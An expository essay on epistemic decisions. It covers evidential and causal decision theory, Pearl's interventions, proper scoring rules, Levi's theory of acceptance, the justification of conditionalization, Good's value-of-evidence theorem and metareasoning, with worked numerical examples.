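# Epistemic decisions: whether an agent can choose its own beliefs and inferences without treating them as causal interventions

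## Beliefs, decisions and interventions: the terms of the question

An epistemic decision is an agent's choice of its own belief, or of the inference that will produce that belief. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reproduces an example from William James's "The Sentiment of Rationality". A climber in the Alps is stuck and can escape only by jumping a wide gap. The climber has never attempted anything like it, and so can't estimate the odds from past experience. A climber who feels sure of success jumps well and lands safely, while one who doubts hesitates too long, jumps badly and falls.

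James thought it obvious that the climber should believe in success. Suppose the climber agrees, and can somehow bring the confidence about. Is that like choosing an action? It looks like one: there are at least two options, they lead to different outcomes, and one outcome is much better. In that respect confidence resembles a run-up, which also improves the odds. But confidence is an opinion about how the jump will go, and an opinion can be mistaken in a way that a run-up cannot. It is also hard to see what evidence could settle this particular opinion beforehand, since the chance of success depends on which opinion the climber forms. (The philosopher Hilary Greaves gave a case of this sort a formal treatment in 2013.)

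Most beliefs are unlike the climber's. Believing that it will rain, for example, does not make it rain. The question still arises for these beliefs, because deliberate reasoning involves choosing what to think about and when to stop, and those choices shape the resulting belief. Explaining when such choices are good requires some terms from probability and decision theory.

### Credences and expected utility

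A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Under conditioning, the standard rule for revising credences, an agent that learns only E changes its credence in H to its old conditional probability P(H | E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Suppose someone has credence 0.3 in a storm, and thinks that the barometer reads low before 90% of storms and on 20% of days without a storm. A low reading then has probability 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. After seeing a low reading, the person should have credence 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, in a storm.

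An outcome's utility is a number for how good the agent considers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he will pass anyway, and also if he will fail anyway, so he does not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The weights must therefore be the probabilities of the outcomes *if* the agent does the act, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

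Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. With S ranging over the possible states of the world and u standing for utility, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

This is how good the agent would expect the world to be on learning, as a piece of news, that it had done A. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about. In David Lewis's version, each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, and

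U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K).

Here the weights P(K) are the same for every act, since the agent keeps its present opinion about how the world is and works out how each act would fare. The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two quantities more compactly. EDT maximizes E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who actually do a. CDT maximizes E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set everyone's act to a.

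Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential formula gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking one box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Under the causal formula, taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the agent's credence that the million is there, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

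CDT won much of its support from more ordinary cases. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky imagines a parasite that makes people enjoy petting cats. In an experiment, 20% of the people who pet a kitten carry the parasite, against 10% of those who leave it alone, and the kitten itself is parasite-free. A follower of EDT leaves the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection. But petting this kitten is only a symptom of infection and cannot cause it, and most people side with CDT here. A belief can likewise be evidence of something good without causing it. When a careful engineer concludes that a bridge is sound, her conclusion is evidence that the bridge is sound but does not make it so.

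### Observing a conclusion and setting one

A causal intervention sets a variable from outside, so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes but still has its usual effects. Pearl (2013) illustrates this with a barometer in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who squeezes the barometer until it reads low should leave their credence in a storm at 0.3, using the numbers above. Ordinary conditioning on "the barometer reads low" would treat the two cases alike. Pearl therefore writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody deliberately holds X at x, and keeps P(y | x) for observation.

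English grammar marks a similar difference. Yudkowsky uses a familiar pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because Kennedy was certainly shot. Only people who believe in a second gunman accept "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have". We judge the first sentence by adding the supposition that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy to everything else we know, and the second by changing Oswald's act, leaving the past before it alone, and working forward. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the two operations differ even in a very small model, in which X and Y share a cause and neither affects the other. In that model, observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X to 1 leaves Y = 1 with probability p.

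For beliefs, the smallest useful graph has three variables:

truth → conclusion → action

Truth is whether the bridge is sound, conclusion is what the engineer decides about it after an inspection, and action is whether she crosses. In Pearl's models each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance, so the probability of any combination of values is a product:

P(truth) × P(conclusion | truth) × P(action | conclusion).

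An intervention on the conclusion deletes the middle factor and puts the chosen value into the last factor. The causes of the conclusion keep their old probabilities, and only the probabilities of its effects can change. Suppose that half of all bridges like this one are sound, that the inspection is right nine times in ten whether or not the bridge is sound, and that the engineer crosses exactly when she concludes "sound". An onlooker who learns that she has concluded "sound" should be certain that she will cross and 90% confident that the bridge will hold. If something outside her sets her conclusion to "sound", she is still certain to cross, but the probability that the bridge will hold is 50%.

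Is an agent's *choice* of conclusion better described as conditioning or as intervening? Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued that much of the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory (CDT) is about this distinction. Evidential theorists condition on an event, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the event about, so they calculate different probabilities and can reach different answers. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* took up the suggestion that CDT is best understood through interventions and extended the analysis.

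Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, thinks the suggestion relies on an ambiguity in the word "intervention". In the technical sense, an intervention requires some cause of the variable that is independent of the variable's other causes in the model, and a genuine choice may have no such cause. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's dispositions fully determine the choice, and that the predictor sometimes errs only because the evidence about those dispositions is imperfect. Nothing in that model is an intervention on the choice, yet the agent still chooses. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have a will independent of its causes. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles would count as interventions, but the agent doesn't control them. The worry seems even stronger for conclusions, because a conclusion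 that came from something independent of the evidence would look more like a lapse of attention than a free choice.

Schwarz also shows that conditioning on an intervention does not always remove a misleading correlation. Suppose an agent divides its credence evenly between two causal hypotheses. An intervention I and an outcome O are independent under both, but each has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. Because I is evidence for the first hypothesis, learning I raises the agent's credence in O from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that simply conditioned on its interventions would therefore act on a correlation it knows to be spurious. Schwarz's remedy is to return to Lewis's formula, a close variant of which Brian Skyrms had reached. This formula holds the credences in the hypotheses fixed across acts, so two-boxing has the higher expected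 utility without any reference to interventions.

This remedy helps little with beliefs. The engineer cannot influence whether the bridge is sound, so its soundness belongs to the hypotheses K. Before she takes the inspection into account, the formula gives a sound bridge a weight of 0.5 whichever conclusion she is evaluating. The calculation therefore leaves out the connection between her conclusion and the truth, as it did when an intervention cut the arrow. She could evaluate her options after taking the inspection into account, when the weight will be 0.9 or 0.1, but by then she will already have formed the belief she was supposed to be choosing.

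### What makes a belief a good one

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the usual illustration of how beliefs differ from other mental states. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list includes eggs and the man buys none, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective's notes include eggs that the man did not buy, the mistake is in the notes. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the notes because it ought to change when it does not match the world, whereas a desire or an intention is like the list because the world is meant to change to match it. The climber's confidence is an awkward case because, as a belief, it ought to match the climber's prospects, but it also changes those prospects until they match it.

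If beliefs are to be options in a decision, they need a utility that respects their direction of fit. Epistemic utility measures how good a belief state is as a belief state, usually by its closeness to the truth, with nothing added for comfort or profit. The commonest measure is the quadratic score. An agent with credence x in a proposition takes a loss of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, so that a smaller loss means a more accurate belief. If the proposition has probability p, the expected loss from holding credence x is

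p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on x. The second is zero when x equals p and positive everywhere else, so the credence with the lowest expected loss, calculated using probability p, is p itself. A scoring rule is proper if every probability function has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated using that same function. At probability 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, while a credence of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30, even though the proposition is probably true.

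Some natural-looking measures fail this test. Suppose the loss for credence x is its distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. At probability 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4x, which is 0.42 for credence 0.7 but only 0.30 for credence 1. Anyone who chose credences to minimize this expected loss would raise every credence above 0.5 to 1 and lower every credence below 0.5 to 0.

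If the probability p stays fixed as the chosen credence x varies, a proper score gives the best expected score to the credence the agent already has, so choosing a credence seems harmless. In the climber's case p changes with x, so the proof of this result does not apply.

### A belief, a rule or a computation

People use "choosing what to believe" for at least three things. The engineer might choose a belief, such as a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is sound. She might choose an updating rule, which gives the credence to hold after each possible inspection result. Or she might choose a computation, such as recalculating the load or studying the drawings for another hour, or choose to stop. Adopting a belief or an updating rule is an epistemic act, which one can evaluate like any other option. Choosing a computation also counts as an epistemic decision because the computation leads to a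 belief, although running it is not itself adopting one.

It matters whether a writer means choosing a credence or choosing a rule for forming one. Before the engineer inspects anything, the probability that the bridge is sound is 0.5. If she sets her credence to 0.9 by intervention, her expected quadratic loss is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 she would get by staying at 0.5. If she instead adopts the rule of holding 0.9 after a good inspection and 0.1 after a bad one, her expected loss is 0.09. Half the time this rule also gives her a credence of 0.9, but she has replaced the mechanism that produces her conclusion with another that still depends on the truth. Pearl's framework allows this kind of intervention, which alters the function that governs a variable without fixing the variable's value. So an agent can evaluate rules by their effects and get sensible answers, at least where its beliefs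 do not influence what they are about.

Choosing a computation is different again, because the engineer who decides to check the load a second time is not choosing the answer. The extra hour of checking makes her conclusion more reliable. If the second check made her right 95 times in 100 instead of 90, and she adjusted her credences to suit, her expected loss would fall from 0.09 to 0.0475, and she could weigh that reduction against the hour. People also plainly have control over this kind of epistemic decision, such as whether to keep reading, whereas hardly anyone can raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.9 just by deciding to.

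The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A rule that prescribes the same credence whatever the result amounts to a belief. Someone who takes up a line of thought because they know where it will end has more or less chosen the conclusion.

These distinctions raise the question of whether anyone can define a choice of belief without circularity. The formulas for EDT and CDT both take credences as given and return a choice of act. An agent that chooses its credences needs something to evaluate them with, but it can't take its credences as given because they are what it is choosing. Abram Demski's essay *FixDT* illustrates this difficulty with the example of magic that works only for those who believe in it. An agent that starts from a fixed prior can use the magic only if it already happens to believe in it. Demski's proposal reverses the usual order, in which an agent first works out what is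 true and then what to do.

A second question is what goes wrong when an agent evaluates its own conclusions causally. As the bridge example illustrates, a conclusion set from outside still influences action but is no longer connected to the truth, so an agent that ranks conclusions by their effects may favour one that the evidence does not support. The solution might be a different decision theory, a different utility function, or a different set of options, in which the agent chooses among rules or computations instead of beliefs.

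Another question is whether an agent that makes such choices is modifying itself. Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to the procedure that produces its later beliefs or actions. Adopting a new updating rule seems to fit this definition, but choosing one computation over another seems to fit only if what the agent learns from the computation changes how it will choose the next one. Otherwise, the procedure that made the choice remains in place.

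## Decisions about belief when believing changes nothing, 1967 to 2006

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the American philosopher Isaac Levi treated accepting a hypothesis as a kind of bet. Someone who accepts a hypothesis gains information if it is true and makes a mistake if it is false, while suspending judgment avoids the mistake but forgoes the information. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, describes the book as outlining a programme to rebuild epistemology on decision theory, a project that occupied Levi for decades afterwards.

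Part of the motive was a puzzle about how belief relates to probability. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is a problem for defining belief as high credence, such as a credence of at least 99%. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, every ticket is almost sure to lose. Under that definition, a person holds the inconsistent beliefs that each ticket will lose and that one of them will win. Spohn sorts the responses in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*. Richard Jeffrey gave up on belief and kept only probabilities. Spohn prefers to develop separate theories of belief and probability. Levi kept both and connected them. In his account, a person's beliefs determine which possibilities have credences at all, and the credences help determine which possibilities the person should exclude next.

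### Accepting a hypothesis as a gamble

Levi was concerned with full belief, in which a person sees no serious possibility of being wrong. Following the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, he held that people therefore don't need to justify to themselves what they already fully believe, but do need to justify changing their minds. So in Levi's theory people choose changes of belief, and the simplest change is to add a new belief.

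An inquirer begins with a question and a list of its strongest possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The options are to accept one of these answers, to accept that the truth lies somewhere among several of them, or to suspend judgment among them all. Q(h) is the inquirer's credence in an answer h. M(h) measures how little h says: the informational value of h is 1 − M(h), so a more specific answer has a lower M. M obeys the laws of probability, but it is not a degree of confidence. Finally, the index of boldness, q, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how much risk of error the inquirer will run for the sake of information. In the form that Spohn takes from Levi's later work, the expected epistemic utility of accepting h is

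EV\*(h) = Q(h) − q × M(h).

The inquirer should reject each of the strongest answers for which this number is negative, and accept that one of the others is true.

An expected-utility calculation gives the same formula. Let the utility of accepting h be a weighted average of truth (1 if h is true and 0 if it is false), with weight α, and informational value, with weight 1 − α. The expected utility is then αQ(h) + (1 − α)(1 − M(h)). Dividing by α and dropping the term that is the same for every option gives Levi's expression, with q = (1 − α)/α. If q is at most 1, truth has at least half the weight, so no false answer, however informative, is worth more than a true one.

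Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a bridge. Her credences are 0.7 that metal fatigue caused it, 0.2 that corrosion did, and 0.1 that a casting flaw did. If the three answers are equally informative, each has an M of 1/3, and the options compare as follows.

| Option | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "fatigue" | 0.633 | 0.533 | **0.400** |
| Accept "fatigue or corrosion" | 0.767 | **0.567** | 0.300 |
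| Suspend judgment | **0.800** | 0.500 | 0.100 |

A cautious engineer suspends judgment, a bolder one rules out the casting flaw, and a very bold one concludes that the cause was fatigue. Each engineer can check the three causes one at a time, because Q and M both add up across separate answers, so dropping any answer with a negative value raises the total.

The same numbers yield a second measure of how firmly she believes something. She rules out the casting flaw once her boldness exceeds 0.3 and corrosion once it exceeds 0.6, but she doesn't rule out fatigue even at the maximum boldness of 1. Levi subtracts these figures from 1 to get degrees of potential surprise, here 0.7, 0.4 and 0. A claim is as plausible as its denial would be surprising, so "fatigue or corrosion" is plausible to degree 0.7, the degree of surprise for the casting flaw. Unlike a probability, the plausibility of a conjunction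 always equals that of its least plausible part. Someone who believes everything above a certain degree of plausibility therefore never ends up with beliefs that contradict each other, which the 99% definition allowed.

If the question is which ticket will win the lottery, Q and M are both one in a million for every ticket, so EV\* is never negative. The inquirer excludes no ticket and suspends judgment. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers, each with an M of 1/2, and an inquirer with almost any boldness accepts that the ticket will lose. Acceptance in Levi's theory therefore depends on the question being asked. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, argues that this is not a serious problem, since people inquire only when they have a question to answer. To block the paradox, Olsson forbids inquirers to add answers to different questions all at once.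 They must consider the tickets in turn, and each exclusion makes the remaining tickets more likely to win. With a 99% threshold for acceptance, the exclusions stop when 99 tickets remain.

That avoids the contradiction, but the result is uncomfortable. The inquirer now fully believes that the winner is among the last 99 tickets, which initially had a probability of about one in ten thousand. An inquirer who started from the last ticket would be just as sure that the winner is among the first 99.

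Levi's rule also conflicts with the idea that epistemic utility is accuracy alone. Under the quadratic score, the engineer's credence of 0.1 in a casting flaw has an expected loss of 0.09. If she rules the flaw out, and so in effect lowers her credence to 0, the expected loss rises to 0.10. At a boldness of 0.5, she accepts the higher loss in return for a more definite answer. The evidence does not determine how bold she should be, so two engineers with identical evidence and credences may reasonably believe different things. In Levi's theory, giving up a belief is a simpler decision, because it adds no belief that could be false. The inquirer only has to keep the loss of information small.

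### Can anyone decide to believe?

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that nobody can adopt a belief at will. Somebody who could do so could acquire a belief whether or not it was true. If fully aware of doing this, they would know that the resulting state had nothing to do with the facts. But believing something means taking the world to be a certain way. Williams doubts that the person could seriously regard such a state as a belief, as "something purporting to represent reality" (quoted in Kearl 2023, *Epistemic control without voluntarism*).

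If a stranger offers the engineer $1,000 to believe for one minute that the bridge is made of glass, she can picture a glass bridge or say the words, but she cannot make herself believe it. William Alston, writing in 1989, thought believing at will is psychologically impossible, though some other kind of creature might be able to do it. Williams made the stronger claim that the idea of believing at will is confused, so it is unclear what having this ability would amount to.

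Williams's argument is aimed at beliefs that people would adopt regardless of truth, whereas Levi's inquirer pays attention to truth throughout and has no prize money to consider. Boldness still seems to be a problem, however. An engineer who rules out a casting flaw at a boldness of q = 0.5 can see that she would not have ruled it out at q = 0.2, and it is hard to see how she could notice this and remain free of doubt. A possible answer is Levi's distinction between commitment and performance, which Olsson counts among the foundations of Levi's epistemology. If full belief is a commitment to treat something as settled, people can decide to undertake it even if they do not always live up to it. Williams may not have meant this kind of commitment by belief, however.

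Some philosophers doubt that people exercise any agency over their beliefs, even when they reason carefully. Galen Strawson held that a thinker acts only by turning to a problem and bringing a wandering mind back to it, and otherwise waits for something to come to mind. Hilary Kornblith added that people who reach a conclusion do not first decide to reach it, and called epistemic agency mythology. Jenkins, in *The activity of reasoning*, replies that these sceptics look at the parts of reasoning and overlook the whole. Someone may walk around a room to stretch their legs without consciously setting that aim, but the walk is still something they do. Reasoning about whether p is likewise an activity whose aim is to know whether p. A judgment or an inference belongs to the activity if the thinker makes it in pursuit of that aim, so the thinker is active throughout.

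Jenkins avoids resting the case on Richard Moran's argument that reasoners know what they are doing without observing themselves, as people know their own intentional actions. People also know without observation that they are in pain, and being in pain is not an action. The argument from aims seems better, but the aim of knowing *whether* p favours neither p nor its negation. Williams could accept that this aim gives thinkers control over an inquiry while the reasons they find determine its conclusion.

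Kearl instead locates the control in conditional beliefs, which are plans for thinking, much as intentions are plans for acting. Both respond to reasons. Suppose Tia draws 99 of the 100 balls in an urn, sees that all of them are black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham draws the same 99 balls, and then a hammer blow happens to make him equally confident. According to Kearl, only Tia has made an inference, because the conditional belief "the last ball is black if the first 99 were" guided her thinking and had no part in Ham's. Tia has control because this plan produced her confidence, even though she could not have become confident that the last ball was red just by wanting to. Such a conditional belief is also very close to one line of an updating rule.

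Greaves takes the more deflationary view that a belief's rationality does not depend on whether it is voluntary. A fear of harmless spiders can be irrational even though nobody chose it, and a credence can be too high even though its holder could not help having it. Decision theory can then rank credences as it ranks acts, and talk of "choosing" a credence is not meant literally. This is enough to defend the use of epistemic utility as a standard of rationality, but it helps less with the question of what an agent can do about its beliefs.

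Even where people do have control over their beliefs, deliberation about belief is what philosophers call transparent, meaning that the question whether to believe p gives way to the question whether p. A person wondering whether to believe that it will rain looks at the sky or the forecast, and ordinarily does not consider what would happen if they believed it. Moran observed that self-knowledge works in a related way, since people usually find out whether they believe that it will rain by thinking about the weather instead of examining their own minds. He inferred that they must regard their beliefs as up to them. Jenkins thinks this goes too far, because the method works as long as people's judgments normally settle what they believe.

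Epistemic utility can be reconciled with transparency if believing that it will rain has no influence on the weather. An agent that compares credences by their expected accuracy is thinking about credences and not about rain, but under a proper score its current credence has the highest expected accuracy, so it may as well consider the rain directly. Levi's theory fits transparency less well, because what an inquirer should accept depends partly on how much the inquirer wants a definite answer, which is not a fact about p.

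### A rule for every possible discovery

The natural next step was to evaluate rules for responding to evidence rather than single beliefs. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, asked why a rational agent should update by conditionalizing on what it learns. Philosophers had already offered several justifications, but Greaves and Wallace wanted one based directly on the epistemic good the agent can expect from its way of updating.

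Greaves and Wallace start with a set of states, each of which settles every question on which the agent has an opinion. The agent has a credence p(s) in each state s. It is about to learn which proposition is true in a partition {E₁, …, Eₙ}, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. An epistemic act a assigns to every state s a credence function a(s), the credences the agent would hold if s were the actual state. Greaves and Wallace call an act available only if it assigns the same credence function to any two states in which the agent learns the same thing. Without this restriction, the best act would be to become certain of s in every state s, which the agent could do only if it already knew which state was actual. The agent does not choose the partition, because choosing what to investigate is a separate decision.

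With u(c, s) standing for the epistemic utility of holding credence function c in state s, the expected epistemic utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a(s), s).

An available act comes down to a choice of one credence function aⱼ for each possible discovery Eⱼ. Grouping the states by what the agent learns in them turns the sum into

EU(a) = Σⱼ p(Eⱼ) × [ Σ p(s | Eⱼ) × u(aⱼ, s) ].

The proof now takes two steps, the first of which concerns a single discovery Eⱼ. The quantity in square brackets is the expected utility of holding aⱼ, calculated with the probabilities p(s | Eⱼ). These form a probability function, and under a proper score, the expected utility calculated with a probability function is highest for holding that same function. The bracketed quantity is therefore larger when aⱼ is the old credence function conditioned on Eⱼ than for any other choice.

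The agent can choose its credences for each discovery Eⱼ separately, and the weights p(Eⱼ) are positive and don't depend on its choice. Maximizing every bracket therefore maximizes the total. Conditioning on whatever it learns does this, and any other available act does worse in at least one bracket and hence overall.

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, compares this proof with an older one by Peter M. Brown (1976) that has almost the same structure. Brown measured the value of a credence function by the value of the actions it leads to, and concluded that no rule has a higher expected payoff than conditioning. Other rules can tie with it, because slightly different credences often lead to the same action. With a proper epistemic score there are no ties, because every difference in credence affects the score.

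The theorem depends on the choice of score. Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that Greaves and Wallace's main result does not assume a proper score. It concerns quasi-conditionalization, on which the agent works out the conditional credences, uses them to calculate expected utilities, and adopts whichever credences have the highest. Under a proper score these are the conditional credences themselves, but under an improper one they can differ.

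### A die and an announcement

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and will truthfully announce whether the number is odd or even. A listener might adopt any of these rules for the proposition "it is a six".

| Rule | Credence after "even" | Credence after "odd" | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the announcement | 1/3 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Overreact to "even" | 1/2 | 0 | 0.125 |
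| Ignore the announcement | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.139 |
| Respond the wrong way round | 0 | 1/3 | 0.222 |

A credence that equals the probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p). A listener who stays at 1/6 expects to lose 1/6 × 5/6, or 0.139. A listener who conditions expects to lose 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.222, after hearing "even", and nothing after hearing "odd". The two announcements are equally likely, so the average is 0.111. Any other rule has a higher expected loss than conditioning. The excess is the squared difference between the credence the rule prescribes and the conditional probability, averaged over the two announcements. The listener who ignores the announcement has a credence 1/6 away from the conditional probability in both cases, so the excess is 1/36, or 0.028.

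Holding credence 1 if the number is six and 0 otherwise would have an expected loss of zero, but a listener who hears "even" cannot follow this rule because they cannot tell a six from a two.

### What the proof takes for granted

The listener compares the rules before hearing anything. After hearing "even", a listener who still calculates with the old probabilities for all six faces will favour 1/6. One who leaves out the odd faces will favour 1/3 but, like the engineer who evaluates her options after the inspection, has already done most of the conditioning. The theorem therefore gives the agent a reason to adopt the rule in advance, but less clearly a separate reason to carry it out. The difference doesn't matter in practice for an agent whose rule operates automatically.

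Schoenfield pointed out that the proof requires the agent to be certain that it will learn Eⱼ exactly when Eⱼ is true. This holds for the die but not in many ordinary cases. Someone about to turn on the radio may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could also be raining there without the radio mentioning it. Schoenfield proved that the best rule in general is to condition on the proposition *that one has learned* P, which can differ from conditioning on P.

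Conditioning on a proposition can give a different credence from conditioning on having learned it, as a change to the die example shows. Suppose the announcer always calls "even" when the number is six, does so half the time when it is two or four, and otherwise stays silent, and the listener knows this. Conditioning on "the number is even" gives a credence of 1/3 in a six. But half of all calls of "even" follow a six, so conditioning on "I have learned that the number is even" gives 1/2. Silence rules out a six, which lowers the credence to 0, but a listener who treats silence as no information stays at 1/6. The expected loss is 0.083 for a listener who takes account of how the information arrived and 0.111 for one who does not.

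Schoenfield doubts that we can always describe what people learn with a proposition that is true exactly when they learn it, as "the announcer called 'even'" is for the listener. This would require people to learn only propositions about their own experience, and never to miss one that is true. But a radio listener may fail to notice that the reporter has a British accent, and small children learn about the world before they can think about their experiences. The two-step proof still works if propositions of the form "what I learned was X" replace the Eⱼ, because exactly one of them is true in every case. An agent that learns P must then be certain that it has learned P, which requires a lot of self-knowledge.

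For a theory of epistemic decisions, the most important assumption is that the truths in question do not depend on which belief the agent chooses. This assumption is built into the formula for expected utility, which uses the same p(s) for every act. Both steps of the proof use it. If the probabilities in a bracket changed with aⱼ, a proper score would no longer guarantee that conditioning is the best choice. And if the weights p(Eⱼ) also changed, the agent could not consider the possible discoveries one by one.

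When the assumption holds, evidential and causal decision theory lead to the same choice of rule. The listener's choice neither affects the die nor provides evidence about how it landed, so P(S | A) and P(S) are the same for every state. The assumption fails in the climber's case and in the puzzle cases that Greaves published in 2013.

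## Choosing which inferences to make: metareasoning and the trouble with causal evaluation

The listener in the die example decides how to respond to an announcement but not whether to hear it. Inquirers usually have to choose whether to look, whom to ask and how long to go on thinking. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that when looking is free, an agent that maximizes expected utility can never expect to lose by looking before it chooses.

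### The value of free evidence

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier against the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. On the logical view both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

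Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's answer. An agent must choose one of several acts Aⱼ, and each is worth u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ) if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The most it can expect from choosing at once is

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ).

If the agent first carries out a free experiment, it can choose the best act for whichever result Eₖ it sees. Each result then contributes P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ). Since P(Eₖ) × P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), the total is

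Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ).

Swapping the first two operations in this expression gives the value of choosing at once, because the probabilities of the results add up to 1 under each hypothesis. With the maximum on the inside, the agent picks the best act for each result, whereas after the swap it has to pick one act for all of them. Picking separately is never worse, and it is better unless the same act is best for every result.

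Suppose that crossing the bridge is worth 1 to the engineer if it holds and −4 if it collapses, and that staying put is worth 0. If her credence that the bridge is sound is 0.5, crossing has an expected utility of −1.5, so she stays. Now suppose she can inspect it first, with a method that is right nine times in ten. After a good result, crossing has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and after a bad one she stays put, so the inspection is worth 0.25 on average. If a collapse were worth −10, she would stay put after either result, and the inspection would neither help nor harm her.

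Before Good, Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note in the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved a version in 1954. Good came close to treating a piece of thinking as an act when he noticed that the proof also applies to evidence the agent already has. Consulting one's own records is an observation like any other, so it is worth continuing to consult them as long as this takes practically no time or effort.

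In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must be sure that it will condition on the result and then choose the best act. The experiment must also not change what it tests. Skyrms illustrates a violation of this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it.

The theorem also depends on the decision theory, since it holds for causal decision theory (CDT) but not for evidential decision theory (EDT). Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor is just as reliable about people who look. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever the opaque box contains, and taking both is evidence that it is empty. On the earlier figures, looking first is worth $11,000 to this agent and one-boxing without looking is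 worth $990,000, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A follower of CDT takes both boxes either way and has no reason to avoid the information. Causal evaluation therefore seems to have the advantage when an agent is deciding whether to find something out.

### Computations as acts with a price

Thinking takes time, and an agent with limited time has to decide what to think about. This is metareasoning. Good applied the idea to chess programs in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory in a series of works up to 1991. In their theory, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual decision minus the cost of computing. In the notation of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which brings the theory to language models, a computation c takes the agent from its present belief state b to a new state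 b′ with probability P(b′ | c). For a single computation followed by action, the value is

VOC(c, b) = Σ P(b′ | c) × maxₐ U(a | b′) − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c).

The first two terms are Good's comparison between choosing after a result and choosing now. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. If the engineer's inspection costs 0.1, its value is 0.15 and she should do it, but at a cost of 0.3 she should not.

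*Learning to select computations* (2017) explicitly assumes that computations have no external effects. Apart from the penalty for performing them, they matter only because they change beliefs and thereby decisions, so the agent gets no credit for simply holding one belief rather than another.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) turned this into a sequential decision problem in *Selecting Computations*. The state is the list of results so far. The agent can run another computation, which lowers its utility by a fixed amount c and adds an uncertain result to the list, or it can stop and take the act that now has the highest expected utility. The value of a strategy is therefore the expected utility of the final act minus c times the expected number of computations.

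In this model, the expected number of computations under the best strategy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the original version of the bridge example, perfect information would let the engineer cross exactly when the bridge is sound, which is worth 0.5. If c is 0.05 per check, she should expect to make at most ten checks. The actual number can be larger, and in some problems it has no upper limit. Suppose an option's success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds, and the alternative succeeds half the time. Simulated successes and failures can keep cancelling out, and if c is small enough, the best strategy is to continue whenever they are nearly equal in number. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the best strategy will still stop eventually, with probability 1.

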